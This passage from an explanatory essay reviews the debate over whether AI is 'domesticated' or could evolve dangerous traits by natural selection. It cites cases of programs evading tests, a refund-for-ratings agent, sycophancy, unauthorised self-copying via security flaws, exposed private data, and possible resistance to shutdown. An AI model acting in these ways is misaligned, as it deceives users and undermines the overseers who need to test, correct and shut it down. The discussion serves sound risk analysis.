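Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution occurs. But Hendrycks's conclusion is about traits, and the difference greatly affects which traits spread.

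They describe the difference with Darwinian spaces, a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness varies with small changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they spread at different rates but don't mutate.

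Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the paradigm cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so features pass between lineages as well as down them. Engineers make large changes at once and can partly predict the effects. Most importantly, people choose which systems to develop, release and withdraw. People chose to develop GPT-5, for example, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

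Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing tangles the lines of descent until natural selection no longer works well, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as one reason AI could evolve so fast. Both effects are possible, because borrowing weakens the link between a feature and the lineage that first had it but also spreads the feature to many other lineages. In OpenEvolve, migration between islands spread both good programs and exploits.

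Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is more domesticated than the house cat, which mostly chooses its own mates. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and they would be domesticated as long as people decided which ones to copy.

A capable AI might learn which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to explain. This reply is insufficient because Ofria's programs evaded his test without having any motives to hide, and Harris showed that deception can spread simply because it raises fitness. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that natural selection would be responsible for deception only if it built up over many generations without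 the developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make very capable AI systems dangerous if those systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* responded to Boudry and Friederich, and Boudry answered in July 2026 with the PNAS letter *Domesticated, not feral*. Boudry's longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, goes through the objections one by one.

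Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that AI selection is not under central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all shape which models spread. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, or an attacker for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, done by many breeders at once, just as thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme. The dogs diverged because their owners wanted different things, and Boudry expects AI systems to diverge for the same reason.

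Breeders with different aims can still favour the same trait. People are more likely to keep a model that pleases them, whatever they want it for, so the ability to win approval could spread under nearly all breeders.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, and a fault in an AI model can do wider harm because every copy has it.

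Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for what people lose by forgoing a technology. For example, he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that a stricter standard may suit risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

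The two sides agree on the most important prohibition but disagree about how close AI is to the situation it would prevent, which depends largely on facts.

### Who controls copying

People still start nearly all the copying of models. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that downloads already amount to natural selection, since the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, but it is domestication in Boudry's sense because a person chose each model that was downloaded.

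*Evolvable AI* presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry notes that people set the programming tests that determined which agents could reproduce. The experiment supports Boudry, because the agents could not choose which agents became parents.

The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite one preprint in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They add that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, though it makes an ecosystem possible. Evolution would also require the copies to differ, pass on their differences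 and last for many generations on hardware that somebody pays for. Neither side cites a population of AI agents that meets these conditions outside human control.

If such a population did appear, Boudry expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But most computer viruses don't mutate, as he and Friederich point out, so that record is mainly evidence of how defenders cope with programs written by people, and weaker evidence of how they would cope with programs that evolve in response to the defence.

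Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose checking five properties of any AI deployment:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or weights persist
- what produces variation, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own code
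- what rewards or market pressures select among the variants
- what access it has to browsers, cloud services, robots and other outside systems

A chatbot that only answers questions would have few of these properties. An agent that edits its own memory and rents its own servers could have all five, even if it were less intelligent.

### What markets select for

Hendrycks expects competition to favour ruthless AI. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that fierce competition between companies doesn't make their products ruthless. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Governments in an arms race also want their powerful weapons to be safe from turning on them.

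Aviation is a favourable example because everyone hears about a plane crash and knows which airline was involved, whereas users may never notice that an AI system misled them. Boudry remarks that current systems are obedient and cooperative, even sycophantic, and takes this as a sign of successful domestication. But flattery can also spread because users like it, even though it makes the advice worse. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds for good ratings likewise pleased users while doing its job worse. Boudry also cites a commentator's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests, which shows that companies select for good test results. It is harder to establish whether the models behave as well outside the tests.

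Formal models of the kind requested on Marginal Revolution now exist, and they don't fully support either side. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI behaviour affects how the human population grows, and people's responses affect which AI systems reproduce. Selection can favour AI that helps people even when helping reduces its immediate reproduction, because systems built on the same technology may fail together, and people may then prefer to restore the ones that benefited them.

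Suppose, for illustration, that unhelpful systems multiply 10% faster than helpful ones. Over ten generations, their numbers grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, relative to helpful systems. If a shared failure then hits both types equally and people are three times as likely to restore a helpful system as an unhelpful one, the helpful type ends up about 16% ahead. If failures happen only every twenty generations, the unhelpful type gains a factor of 6.7 between failures, which is more than the threefold preference can offset.

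The paper finds that this advantage can disappear as AI becomes more autonomous, as growing AI populations spread human resources more thinly, or as people lose the incentive to give targeted support. Even where selection still favours helpfulness, it may favour too little of it for humans to survive. The same process can therefore produce either Boudry's domesticated AI or Hendrycks's selfish AI, depending on how heavily AI still relies on people.

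Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, examine what happens when the breeders' own target is wrong. In their model, each lineage chooses action a with probability f, and that action succeeds with probability p. Only individuals that choose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when f = p, and any other value costs it

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

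in average log growth per generation. If p is 0.7 but the evaluator rewards f = 0.5, the loss is 0.082, so the lineage typically falls about 8% further behind a correct one in each generation.

Testing more variants doesn't help, because the lineage only reaches the wrong target sooner. Selection by the environment can eventually correct the error, but slowly. If one individual in a million starts with the right behaviour, its descendants need about 170 generations to make up half the population. This correction is also an improvement only because success in the model is defined as growth. Where people want something other than growth, the same process would undo a breeder's good choices just as steadily.

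### Whether more intelligent systems stay controllable

Farmers bred cattle for milk and wheat for larger grains, and neither trait helps the organism escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider this the main flaw in comparing AI with domesticated species. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species, so successful selection would gradually weaken the developers' control.

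Boudry answers with chess programs, which programmers have selected for strength for decades and which now far outplay any grandmaster without being any harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can act only on the board. Boudry and Friederich describe its goal as narrow and note that it has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to build systems that have this awareness, because they will be more useful. The chess record may not apply to those systems.

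More recent evidence suggests that usefulness and control conflict somewhat. In Das and colleagues' experiment, self-modification made personal assistants more useful but less safe. However, exposing private data, as these assistants did, is very different from resisting shutdown, and the experiment didn't select for intelligence over many generations.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that real deception serves an interest. A moth with false markings on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by misleading someone, because its future copies don't depend on it. Developers do consider users' ratings and purchases when deciding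 which models to keep, which weakens that claim. Still, a lineage that gets better at lying in each generation would be evidence of Darwinian selection, whereas a model that sometimes repeats falsehoods from its training text is not.

Telling the two apart requires following the same traits across many generations of models. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and to run shutdown tests specified in advance. If agents in the more capable lineages became steadily harder to shut down, that would support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. If they became more capable with no change in the shutdown results, Boudry's chess programs would seem the better comparison.
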